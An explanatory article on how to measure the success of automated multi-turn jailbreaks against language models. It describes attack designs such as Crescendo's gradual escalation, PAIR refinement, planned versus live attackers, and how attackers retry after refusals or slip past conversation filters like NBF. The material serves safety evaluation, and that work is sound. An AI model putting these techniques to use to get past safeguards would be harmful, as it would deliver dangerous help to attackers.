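# Measuring the success of automated multi-turn jailbreaks reliably

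## What a multi-turn jailbreak test consists of and what its success rate estimates

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter what users send and what the model returns, and in some systems they monitor the model's reasoning before it answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), calls these measures safeguards and defines a jailbreak as "any technique that gets past these safeguards". In tests published in July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

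The simplest jailbreak is a single message. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the harmful request over a conversation, so that no one message has to contain all of it. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described an early technique called Crescendo, which opens with a general question and then builds each message on what the model has just said. They first ran it by hand, then automated it with a tool called Crescendomation. Benchmarks at the time covered only single messages. Russinovich and colleagues wrote that multi-turn test sets are hard to build because each message depends on the model's previous reply. The number of methods has since grown quickly, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 by August 2026 in their survey, *SoK*.

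An automated test uses a program in place of a human attacker. The program holds one or more conversations with the model about each harmful request on a list. The tester then reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

### One test from goal to verdict

The tester first chooses a target, which is the model or deployed system under test, and an attacker, which is the program (usually another language model) that writes the user's side of the conversation. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. The test uses a list of harmful requests, each called a goal.

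One mild goal that Russinovich and colleagues used is a rant about inflation, filled with profanity. Suppose the target's developer has trained it not to write such things. The attacker reads the goal and opens with a general question about prices. The target answers politely, and the judge gives the answer 1 out of 5 because it contains no rant. A control rule checks the score and continues the conversation. The attacker's second message comes closer to the goal, and the target refuses. The control rule now triggers a retry, so the program deletes the refused exchange and the attacker rewords its message. This time the target partly complies, and the judge gives a 3. The third message produces the rant, the judge gives a 5, and the test ends in success.

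Even this short run needs several different counts.

| Term | Meaning | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One attacker message and the target's reply, both kept in the history that the target sees | 3 |
| Query | Any message the target receives, including those whose replies the program later discards | 4 |
| Retry | Discarding a reply and sending another message from the same or an earlier point in the conversation | 1 |
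| Attempt | One conversation that starts from an empty history, with any retries inside it | 1 |

If the control rule had thrown away the whole conversation after the refusal, that would have been a restart, which begins a second attempt. The tester sets a budget that limits how many turns, retries, attempts and queries the attacker may use on each goal.

Published work does not use the word "attempt" consistently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives benchmark results as the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026 the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For its public red-teaming competition that month, Gray Swan counted every user message as an attempt and reported breaks in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. A ten-message conversation therefore counted as ten attempts, while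 a tester who counts conversations would count it as one. Readers need to know what counts as an attempt before they compare such percentages.

### The loop in notation

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, built a framework that runs several published attacks under common conditions, and to do so they had to write all of them as one loop. Slightly simplified, with *x* for the goal and Hₜ₋₁ for the history before turn *t*, it has four steps:

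```
qₜ = A(x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁ … eₜ₋₁)      the attacker writes a message
rₜ ~ M(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)                the target replies, with the history in view
eₜ = J(rₜ, x)  or  J(Hₜ, x)     the judge scores the reply, or the whole conversation
aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ)                  the control rule picks: continue, retry, restart or stop
```

The ~ means the target samples its reply, so the same message can get a different answer on another run. The attacker usually samples too. After each reply, the program adds the pair (qₜ, rₜ) to the history to form Hₜ. If the control rule triggers a retry, the program removes the pair and reruns turn *t* from Hₜ₋₁. The target's history then no longer contains the refusal, but the attacker may keep a record of it and use it to improve the wording.

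Defining success requires a threshold τ and a limit of N turns. In Li and colleagues' definition, the attack succeeds if eₜ reaches τ at any turn up to N, and it ends at the first such turn. One bad reply therefore counts as success, whatever the target would have said later.

The judge's score often has two uses. It determines the verdict, and it can also guide the attacker and the control rule during the conversation, though some designs use a separate scorer for that. Both scorers are distinct from the target's own defences. Li and colleagues separate the judge, which only measures, from the monitor, which can block a reply in a deployed system. When Russinovich and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini chat service by hand in 2024, a filter sometimes removed the output after the underlying model had produced it. They checked those cases on the unfiltered API and marked them as successes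 with an asterisk. That verdict is fair for a test of the model, but a test of the public service would have to count the same conversations as failures, so the tester has to say which of the two is the target.

### Turns and refinement rounds

Another family of attacks also goes back and forth with the target, and it is easy to mistake for a conversation. In *Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement*, or PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the prompt failed, the attacker gets the prompt, the answer and the score back and writes a better prompt. The attacker keeps the full record of what it has tried, while the target answers each prompt "without context or history". In notation, the difference is one missing term:

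```
multi-turn attack:      rₜ ~ M(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)
iterative refinement:   rₖ ~ M(pₖ)
```

Here pₖ is the *k*-th version of the prompt. In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of up to three refinements each, so the target could receive up to 90 queries for one goal, each in a new conversation. This kind of refinement tests whether a single prompt can jailbreak the target, but not whether the target would comply after answering related questions, because its earlier answers are not in the conversation.

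Papers disagree on whether such methods are multi-turn. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), on training attackers for multi-turn jailbreaks, classes PAIR as single-turn because the target does not see the attack history. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists it among multi-turn attacks and treats each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. Li and colleagues say that a multi-turn jailbreak differs in kind from repeating or rephrasing one malicious request, and they exclude single prompts that contain an invented dialogue. Yet their definition also admits attacks that coordinate several separate lines of questioning, and they include TAP, a tree search over candidate prompts, among these. The label in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to check the target's input at the second query. The attack was multi-turn if that input contained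 the first exchange, with a reply that the target itself wrote.

A successful multi-turn attack may not depend on the full conversation history, even though the target can see it. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest attacker messages, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote fresh replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that achieved about the same result as the original attack. On average, roughly half the messages were enough, with an average of 51% for 111 successful five-turn attacks by one method. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Wei and colleagues point out that the discarded messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones. But a success in a multi-turn test does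 not by itself show that the accumulated conversation weakened the target's resistance, and in many cases a single message would have been enough.

### What the success rate estimates

If a test on 100 goals ends with 40 successes, the ASR for that run is 40%. People who publish or read such a figure nearly always also want to know how the target would fare against other requests of the same kind, or whether it is safer than another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the ASR in statistical terms, as an estimate of the attack success probability, α, which the tester cannot observe directly.

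Three choices define α. The first is a distribution of goals, D, meaning the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about. Next comes a success criterion, s, which states exactly which responses count as undesirable. Finally there are the conditions, C, under which the attack takes place, such as the attacker's resources and information and the settings of the target. For a conversation the two quantities can be written side by side:

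```
α   = P[ s(conversation, x) = 1 ],   x drawn from D, conversation held under C
ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(conversationᵢ, xᵢ),   over the n goals actually tested
```

The lower line replaces each part of the upper line with a practical substitute. A finite list of goals replaces D. MT-JailBench, for example, uses 159 requests from HarmBench, a published collection. The judge J, with its verdict reduced to 1 or 0, replaces the criterion s, which the tester wants to measure but has no access to. Chouldechova and colleagues describe s as an oracle, meaning the verdict that a perfectly reliable expert would give.

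The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attempts. Under many counting rules, the ASR counts a goal as a full success even if the attacker fails nineteen times and succeeds on the twentieth. The counting rule is therefore part of the definition of α, and changing the rule changes the quantity being estimated.

Sampling theory and a list of goals are necessary only for estimating a success rate. Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, looks only for examples, and one conversation in which a model gives dangerous help is enough to prove that the model can do so.

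### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that reports the share of patients who survive three years on the standard treatment and the share who survive two years on a new one. The difference between these shares would not be evidence for the new treatment. Enrolling more patients would make the estimate of that difference more precise, but it would still be the wrong difference to measure.

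Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a well-known jailbreak paper for comparing the share of goals broken by at least one of 392 sampled replies with the share broken by a single reply. They similarly object to comparing ASRs across risk areas. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech simply because the people who compiled the list wrote easier requests for adult content.

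The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must measure the probability it stands for. A test can fail this condition if its goals aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large evaluation and compared them with the OpenAI usage policy that the requests were meant to violate. Only one would clearly have broken the policy if a model had complied, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a list reveals little about safety, even if the rest of the test is run carefully. Judge errors can also make ASRs misleading. If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, two equally safe models can end up with different ASRs.

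A precise success criterion can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a criterion that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A program could apply it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Running the same procedure on two models does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained the newer model on the test material, the same test measures different things in the two models. Some differences in procedure are harmless or even necessary. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but one shared definition. Similarly, in a multi-turn test, an attacker that adapts to each reply will send different messages to two different targets, but the comparison can still be sound if the attacker, its budget and the rules were the same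 for both.

### What a conversation adds

The formulas in *Comparison requires valid measurement* deal with a prompt and a response. In a conversation, the conditions C have to cover much more, including what happens after a refusal. When a test consists of one prompt and one reply, a refusal ends the test and the judge records a failure. In the inflation example, the target refused at the second message, and the tester's control rule had to determine what happened next. It could have left the refusal in the history and let the attacker argue against it, removed it and tried other words, gone back to an earlier turn, or started over. Each policy puts the target in a different situation and gives α a different meaning.

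Published methods differ in what they use to steer the attack. Of the five attacks that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, three use whether the target refused, one uses a similarity measure, and one uses the judge's score. The way an attacker handles refusals can also vary within a study. In their manual trials, Russinovich and colleagues allowed up to four attempts per task. When a chat service refused, they edited and resent the message if the interface allowed it, as ChatGPT and Gemini did, and otherwise opened a new chat. Some targets therefore faced an attacker who could erase refusals, while others did not. This made little difference in that study because nearly every attack succeeded on every system, but if two targets had closer results, it could have determined which one looked safer.

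Testers must also decide whether the judge reads only the final reply or the whole conversation. A target may refuse the last request after its earlier replies have supplied much of what the attacker wanted. A judge that reads only the final reply will record a failure, while one that reads the whole conversation may record a success.

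## Choosing between stored conversations and a live attacker

A tester also has to decide where the attacker's messages come from. In a replay, the program takes them from a file, and they stay the same whatever the target says. A live attacker writes each message after reading the target's latest reply. Replay takes much less compute, but the two methods measure different things, and either can produce the higher success rate.

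### Three designs

The most common form of replay stores only the user's side of a conversation. The program sends the first stored message, the target answers, and the program sends the next message with that answer in the history. This is a genuine multi-turn test because the target writes every reply. However, a stored message may not fit the reply before it. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of such conversations and includes five printed examples. In four of them, the last message thanks the target for its earlier answers or refers back to them, which makes little sense if the target refused to answer.

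A tester can instead store the replies as well, so that another model has written the target's side of the history and the target generates only the last reply. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on judge models, treats a multi-turn conversation as a fixed history that the attacker prepares before sending the request. It describes attacks that adapt to intermediate replies as a stronger setting and leaves them for future work. By the definition in the previous section, a stored history is not a multi-turn attack, because the target wrote none of the earlier replies. It is still a realistic threat where the attacker can submit a whole history, which some APIs allow but ordinary chat windows usually do not.

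| Design | Who writes the earlier replies | Question that the success rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored user messages | The target, during the test | How often does the target comply when it receives these messages in this order? |
| Stored history | Another model, before the test | How often does the target comply once a conversation has reached this point? |
| Live attacker | The target, during the test | How often can this attacker make the target comply within its budget? |

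Some tests store a plan but not the wording. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) prepared a plan for each harmful goal, with 4.2 steps on average. During the test, a language model turned each step into a message adapted to the target's replies. Every target therefore faced the same steps, but in different words.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts such attacks as live, because the attacker settles the wording of each message only after seeing the previous reply. The paper also shows that an attack's name does not always reveal its design. ActorAttack, for example, has a component that revises planned messages in response to the target. The attack is live when this component is on, but Feng and colleagues ran it with the component off, which made it a script.

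### A worked example

Suppose an attack has two messages. After the first, the target engages with the topic 60% of the time and deflects otherwise. The stored follow-up is written for a target that has engaged. It succeeds 50% of the time after engagement but only 5% of the time after a deflection. A live attacker sends the same follow-up after engagement, but after a deflection it writes a different message, which succeeds 30% of the time.

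```
stored user messages:   0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32
live attacker:          0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42
stored history:         0.50   (the history shows engagement)
```

The replay gap is the difference between the live attacker's success rate and that of the stored messages on the same target and goals. Here, replay understates the live attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points. The stored history overstates that rate by 8 points because it skips the step at which the target might have deflected. If the stored history had contained a deflection, the same design would have given 5%.

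Now suppose the developer updates the target so that it engages only 30% of the time, and nothing else changes. The success rate of the stored user messages falls from 32% to 18.5%, the live attacker's falls from 42% to 36%, and the stored history's stays at 50%. The same update therefore looks like a large improvement, a modest one or none, depending on the design. All three figures are correct, but only the live attacker's measures the risk from someone who can change tactics.

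### Why a live attacker can do worse than a script

In principle, reading the replies cannot hurt. Let *r* be the target's first reply, *a* the attacker's follow-up, and p(a, r) the chance that this follow-up succeeds after that reply. The attacker with a script must choose one follow-up for all replies, while the adaptive attacker can choose a different one for each:

```
best fixed follow-up:       max over a of E[ p(a, r) ]
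best adaptive follow-ups:   E[ max over a of p(a, r) ]
```

The best adaptive attacker succeeds at least as often as the best attacker with a fixed message, because it can ignore the reply and send that same message. The same is true in longer conversations if both attackers have the same budget and can choose from the same messages.

But the argument is about the best possible adaptive attacker, and the one used in a test may be weaker. Suppose the live attacker in the example writes poor follow-ups, which succeed 30% of the time after engagement and 15% after deflection. Its overall success rate is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24, below the script's 0.32.

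*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens. When a target deflects slightly towards a harmless topic, a live attacker may follow it there. A conversation that begins with a request for help with hacking can end as a discussion of the ethics of hacking, and the attacker gets no help even though the target never refuses. The *SEMA* attacker avoids this by writing all its messages in advance. During training, it tried each plan on a practice model and received a reward if the last reply still served the original goal. Planning also makes it easier to search for a successful attack, because the attacker explores only its own messages and not every combination of messages and replies.

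The later *SEMA-Auto* paper, from October 2026, provides one of the more direct comparisons, testing planned and live attackers on the same goals and targets with the same judges. It also introduces a live attacker that decides when to stop. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench goals, with one attempt per goal and only the final reply judged. TRACE is the attacker from *Not All Turns Matter*. All the attackers in the table except Crescendo were trained against Llama-3.1-8B.

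| Target | SEMA (planned) | Crescendo (live) | TRACE (live) | SEMA-Auto (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 48.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.4% | 49.7% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.5% | 41.5% | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 43.4% | 57.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4% | 30.8% | 30.2% | 66.7% |

The planned attacker beat Crescendo on every target and TRACE on three of the five, even though TRACE had the advantage of deciding when to stop with the same classifier that Feng and colleagues used to score the results. SEMA-Auto beat the planned attacker on every target, but by only 4.4 points on the model both had trained against, compared with 10 to 23 points on the others. On a second set of goals, AdvBench, the planned attacker was slightly ahead on the training model. This is what we would expect from the worked example, because a script depends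 on assumptions about the replies, which are most accurate for the model the attacker practised on. However, the two attackers were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading replies.

Part of SEMA-Auto's lead comes from choosing when to stop. The planned attacker always sends seven messages, so it may succeed at the fourth and still be scored a failure because the target refuses the seventh. When Feng and colleagues counted a success at any turn, the planned attacker's average over the five targets rose from 67.4% to 83.8%, and SEMA-Auto's rose from 82.2% to 88.8%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 5. Counting every turn somewhat favours the longer script, because the judge has more replies to assess. Even so, a tester who compares replay with a live attacker should score both under both rules before concluding that adaptation made the difference.

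The stopping problem also affects live attackers. GOAT, for example, cannot detect success, so it always continues until its turns run out. Its average success rate was 17.6% when only the final reply was scored and 63.0% when success on any turn counted.

Against stronger models, the choice of attacker mattered even more. Feng and colleagues retrained SEMA, TRACE and SEMA-Auto separately against GPT-6 Astra. On the HarmBench goals, SEMA, the planned attacker, succeeded 26.4% of the time and SEMA-Auto 38.4%. TRACE succeeded only 3.8% of the time, the same as Crescendo, which had no training. A tester who used only TRACE or Crescendo would have missed most of the jailbreaks a script could find, despite using a live attacker. A low score from a live attacker is therefore little evidence that a model resists jailbreaks unless the tester has checked that the attacker is competent.

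A live attacker should also have to beat simple repetition. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers that monitor Google's Gemini models, describes such a check. An attacker model had up to ten rounds to break the target and received a record of its earlier rounds. The researchers ran the first round 20 times for each request and calculated how often at least one of ten independent repeats would succeed:

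```
P(at least one success in T repeats) = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T
```

Here M is the number of first-round successes in N runs. If the first round works in 4 of 20 runs, ten independent repeats would succeed about 89% of the time. In the initial experiments, the adaptive rounds did no better than independent repeats, so the attacker's success over ten rounds came from having ten chances, with no measurable benefit from feedback. Those were early trials with one attacker, but the calculation is easy and applies to any live attack that uses several queries.

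### Planned and adaptive prompts in MT-JailBench

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues studied the same choice by swapping parts between attacks. They call prompts "offline" if the attacker drafts the whole sequence before the conversation and "online" if it writes each prompt from the history so far. They replaced the prompt writer in Crescendo, an online attack, with those of four other attacks and left the other parts unchanged. The target was GPT-4o, with at most 5 turns and 20 queries per goal. The swaps lowered the success rate substantially, and changing the prompt writer had a larger effect than changing how the attack repaired failed prompts or decided when to retry.

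Zhang and colleagues also ran all five attacks in full, allowing at most 10 queries per goal and requiring three judges to agree. The attacks with online prompts led here too. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo reached 67.3% and X-Teaming 59.8%, while the three attacks with offline prompts reached between 17.6% and 44.7%. The two online attacks also took the top two places against the other three targets.

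Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the higher rates "may reflect" better use of the target's replies. This caution is justified because the prompt writers differ in much more than timing. Crescendo's works from example conversations, ActorBreaker's builds its questions around people or things connected with the goal, and the one in an attack called Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless request and moves gradually towards the harmful one. Making the parts interchangeable also required simplifying some prompt writers. Chain of Attack, for instance, normally drafts several sequences and picks the most promising, but drafted only one in this experiment.

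The offline attacks were also not pure scripts. All of them could rewrite a failed prompt after seeing the reply, which is why *SEMA-Auto* classes Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door as live attacks. The experiment therefore compares attackers that adapt from the start with attackers that adapt only after a prompt fails. The results favour attackers that adapt from the start, but they do not measure the replay gap.

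### Conversations chosen because they worked

Stored conversations usually come from attacking an earlier model and keeping the attempts that succeeded, which makes them a biased sample.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 conversations on two equally safe models, A and B. Each model fails on 200 of them, but only 50 conversations jailbreak both. If the tester keeps the 200 that jailbroke A and replays them on both models, A fails on all 200 and B on just 50. B appears four times as safe as A, although both failed on 20% of the original 1,000. This assumes each model gives the same answer every time. If A's answers vary, some of the 200 will not work again, and A's failure rate will drop below 100% even though the model hasn't changed. The same bias affects comparisons between successive versions of one model. A new version may resist the conversations that jailbroke the old one and still have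 weaknesses that nobody looked for.

MultiBreak shows how much selection can go into a benchmark. Song and colleagues began with published collections of harmful requests and conversations. They removed near-duplicates and kept the conversations that had worked often enough against commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This left 2,201 conversations and 3,010 goals. They then trained three open models to write new conversations of two to six messages, ran these against four open models, and had two judge models score the results. A conversation entered the benchmark if it succeeded in at least 75% of the model and judge pairings and its content stayed close to the goal. If the results differed between pairings, another model rewrote the conversation for a second try. Song and colleagues discarded the rest, retrained the three writing models on the successes and repeated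 the process. The finished benchmark has 10,389 conversations for 2,665 distinct goals.

This process also changed the mix of goals. High-risk advice, such as unlicensed medical or legal guidance, grew from 8.2% of the original goals to 24.8% of the final benchmark, while fraud and market deception shrank from 20.2% to 8.7%. Song and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how hard the categories are to jailbreak. An overall success rate on MultiBreak therefore gives extra weight to harms the earlier models handled badly. A tester who wants a different mix can report the categories separately or reweight them.

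The MultiBreak conversations are clearly effective, but the size of their lead over older collections depends heavily on the judge. Song and colleagues count the share of conversations that succeed, not the share of goals. With one try each, 74.8% succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini according to the judge Llama Guard, compared with 40.2% for the best older collection, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a set of 537 conversations written by people. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 80.4% and 70.1%, a much smaller difference. Both judges had helped to select the MultiBreak conversations. Under gpt-oss-safeguard, a newer judge that had no part in the selection, one of the older collections scored slightly higher than MultiBreak on three of the five targets.

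Older conversations can also make a new model look safer than it is. Song and colleagues used the same method to prepare 880 conversations against gpt-oss-20b, a stronger open model. With Llama Guard as the judge, 32.4% of these succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 0.6% to 8.7% for the four older collections. GPT-5 was the target throughout, so the low rates reflected the limits of the older messages. The difference was again much smaller with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

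Song and colleagues also tested the same goals with live attackers. On GPT-4.1-mini, with Llama Guard as the judge and one attempt per goal, the stored conversations succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack. However, the stored conversations had already been through rounds of trial, rewriting and selection, while the two live methods ran without the repeated attempts and alternative strategies they normally rely on. The result shows that well-prepared stored conversations can beat a live attacker when its attempts are limited. To compare the methods fairly, a tester would have to count the queries used to prepare the stored conversations.

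### Human conversations as test material

People wrote each message in the MHJ conversations in response to a particular model. Replaying the conversations keeps the human wording, but the messages can't adapt to the model's new replies. The conversations range from 2 to 34 turns, and the people who wrote them labelled them by tactic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* lists 156 that obscure the request, 146 that ask directly, 109 that hide the intention behind a series of innocent steps, and smaller groups for other tactics. This variety makes the dataset useful for finding which tactics a model handles badly.

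It is less reliable as a stand-in for automated attacks. The same paper tested how well a detector that reads only the user's messages could tell attacks from 2,000 ordinary conversations. The measure was the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the detector scored each message separately, it reached 0.81 on MHJ but only 0.50 on 149 successful conversations by a live Crescendo attacker. When it read three messages at a time, the figures were 0.76 and 0.31, so it usually rated the successful Crescendo attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. Testing on MHJ alone would therefore have led to a large overestimate of how well the detector handles Crescendo. The two sets also differ in goals, tactics and authorship, so live adaptation is not the only possible cause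 of the gap.

### Testing defences

A defence changes the target's replies, so it can make a stored conversation fail without stopping a live attacker that adapts to the new replies. The NBF filter tracks a conversation as it develops and tries to block it before it becomes unsafe. When Song and colleagues replayed MultiBreak conversations against GPT-4.1-mini, adding NBF cut the success rate from 71.0% to 19.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested NBF against CrescendoX, a live attacker that combines Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's methods for repairing and retrying prompts. With GPT-4o as the target, CrescendoX's success rate was 84.3% without NBF and 81.1% with it.

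These experiments used different targets, goals and judges, and CrescendoX could retry after a refusal, so the difference between their results does not measure the replay gap. Still, NBF seemed to block most attacks in the replay but to make almost no difference in the live test, where the attacker could try again. A developer who had seen only the replay would have trusted the filter far too much.

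The problem is especially clear for defences that ask questions. Guo and colleagues built a monitor that can instruct the target model to ask about the user's intent before helping. A stored message would not answer the question, and the attack might fail for that reason alone. Their simulated user writes each message based on the previous replies, so it can answer. With the monitor in place, the share of malicious conversations that produced harmful content fell from 86.4% to 9.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. This is better evidence than a replay would have given, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user does not capture the full range of human attackers.

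### Where replay is the better choice

Replay needs no attacker model during the test and no judge to guide the conversation, so it costs far less per goal. Anyone can rerun it, even if the attacker model is no longer available. It is also easier to scale. Song and colleagues point out that two collections written live against particular models, MHJ and SafeDialBench, contain only 537 and 2,037 conversations.

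Using stored conversations also gives every target the same messages. When two versions of a model receive the same file, a difference in their results cannot come from the attacker having better luck with one of them, and the tester can see exactly which conversations changed from failure to success. With stored user messages, the inputs are identical only at the first turn, because each target then adds its own replies to the history. A stored history keeps the entire input the same, so it is better for studying how a model responds to one particular situation.

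Stored conversations suit regression testing, in which a developer reruns old tests after each update to check that earlier problems have not returned. If a stored jailbreak that used to fail now succeeds, something has probably got worse, and the developer can examine the exact exchange. A drop in the success rate is harder to interpret. The update may have made the model safer in general, or it may have fixed only these conversations, perhaps because they were in the training data.

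Stored user messages are therefore better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If they get harmful help from the model, a real user could send the same messages and might get the same result, but if they fail, a better attacker might still succeed. A stored history shows that a model is unsafe only if an attacker could supply that history or bring the model to the same point.

Before relying on replay, a tester can measure the replay gap on a sample of goals. The tester runs a competent live attacker, saves all of its conversations, including the failures, and replays the attacker's messages to the same target with the same judge and counting rule. Saving only the successes would bring back the selection effect. The tester should repeat the measurement after each major update to the target, because the gap depends on the target. In the worked example, the gap grew from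 10 points to 17.5 when the updated model began to deflect more often.

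## Checking whether the models have already seen the test material

A stored conversation may stop working after an update only because the developer trained the target on that conversation. This is one form of contamination, which occurs when the target, the attacker or the judge has been exposed to the test material, or close copies of it, before the test. Contamination usually raises the score on a mathematics exam, but its effect on a jailbreak test depends on which of the three models was exposed.

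### How each model becomes exposed

Attack conversations usually enter a target's training data through safety training. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published a large set for this purpose, XGuard-Train, in *X-Teaming*. They took 10,000 harmful requests from a public collection, WildJailbreak, and had their attack program write two to five plans for each. They ran the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. The set has 30,695 conversations, about three per request, and anyone can add it to a model's training data. *TRACE* (2026), a different paper from the one that introduced the TRACE attacker, describes a target made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 of these conversations.

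Training a target model to refuse the conversations in a test set is a legitimate defence, but it makes those conversations unreliable as a test. The ASR will probably be too low, because the target has been trained to refuse these attacks and may do worse on others. The ASR could also be too high if a public file still contains the harmful replies and a developer includes it in general training data without filtering, because the target might then learn to comply.

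Some public material is used for both training and testing. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses XGuard-Train as the main benchmark for a jailbreak detector. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained partly on multi-turn attacks that Gibbs and colleagues published. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks from the same source in a test set for such classifiers.

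An attacker model may have trained on the goals it is tested on. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, trained an attacker on three public collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and took the five test goals from the same collections. The paper describes no step that kept those goals out of the training data. An attacker will probably do better on a goal it has trained on than on an unfamiliar one, so the ASR will overestimate success on harmful requests in general. It may still be a fair estimate of the risk from someone who can practise on the same request.

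A judge will look more accurate than it is if a tester checks it on labelled replies from its own training data. The ASR could then be too high or too low, since the judge may report false successes on new replies or miss real ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can also optimize a model against a public judge. The model then learns to satisfy the judge without becoming safer, which makes the ASR too low.

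These errors can partly cancel, for example when the target and the attacker were both trained on HarmBench, so a plausible ASR doesn't show that the models are new to the test material. Release dates can rule out some exposures. Yan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as their target, which came out in 2024, the year before XGuard-Train. It could not have been trained on those conversations, although it could have been trained on the older WildJailbreak goals.

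### Why exact matching misses overlapping conversations

The usual check for contamination is to search the training data for the text of each test item. This works poorly for conversations, because much of the text can change while the attack stays the same. In XGuard-Train, for instance, a conversation that originally ended in harmful help now ends in a refusal, so a search for the original would find no exact match even though every attacker message is identical. Replaying the messages against another target also changes all the replies.

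Hu and colleagues used a stricter check. They trained a detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, after removing any test conversation that matched the training data under any of five rules. They count each message as a turn, so two of their turns usually equal one turn as defined earlier.

| What has to match | Overlap that the rule can catch |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | A word-for-word copy |
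| The first two or more messages | Conversations that share an opening and then branch |
| The last two or more messages | The same ending after a different lead-in |
| The first user message | The same opening with different replies |
| The last user message | The same final request, reached by another path |

If the user speaks first and the two sides alternate, the last two rules make the others unnecessary, because conversations with the same opening share a first user message and those with the same ending share a last user message. But both rules require exact matches, so an attack can pass if someone rewords its first and last user messages, even if everything between them is unchanged. The first-message rule can also remove unrelated conversations that begin with the same greeting.

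Hu and colleagues' rules eliminate overlap between conversations made from the same template only where the template produces the same first or last message word for word, although they write that the rules eliminate this overlap. Their training and test sets both contain attacks of the same designs, such as a single harmful message placed late in a harmless conversation. Their detector caught 92.1% of the test jailbreaks and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3%, but part of that difference may come from the detector having been trained on the same designs.

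*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment on ordinary benchmarks in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. Filters that search for shared strings of words did not catch the rephrased questions.

Separating the data by goal first is safer. Yan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Suppose a goal has three conversations and a program assigns each one to a part at random. When one is tested, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 1 − (1/5)² = 96%. Those conversations have different personas and wording, so all five rules may miss them. Keeping all conversations on a goal in the same part prevents this overlap.

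After that split, a tester can compare the attacker's messages by meaning as well as by wording, and read the closest pairs. It also helps to record each conversation's origin, including its goal collection and the program that wrote the conversation. Names alone are unreliable. For the source they call "XGuard", Hu and colleagues cite a benchmark on extremist content rather than the paper that introduced XGuard-Train.

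### Comparing old goals with fresh ones

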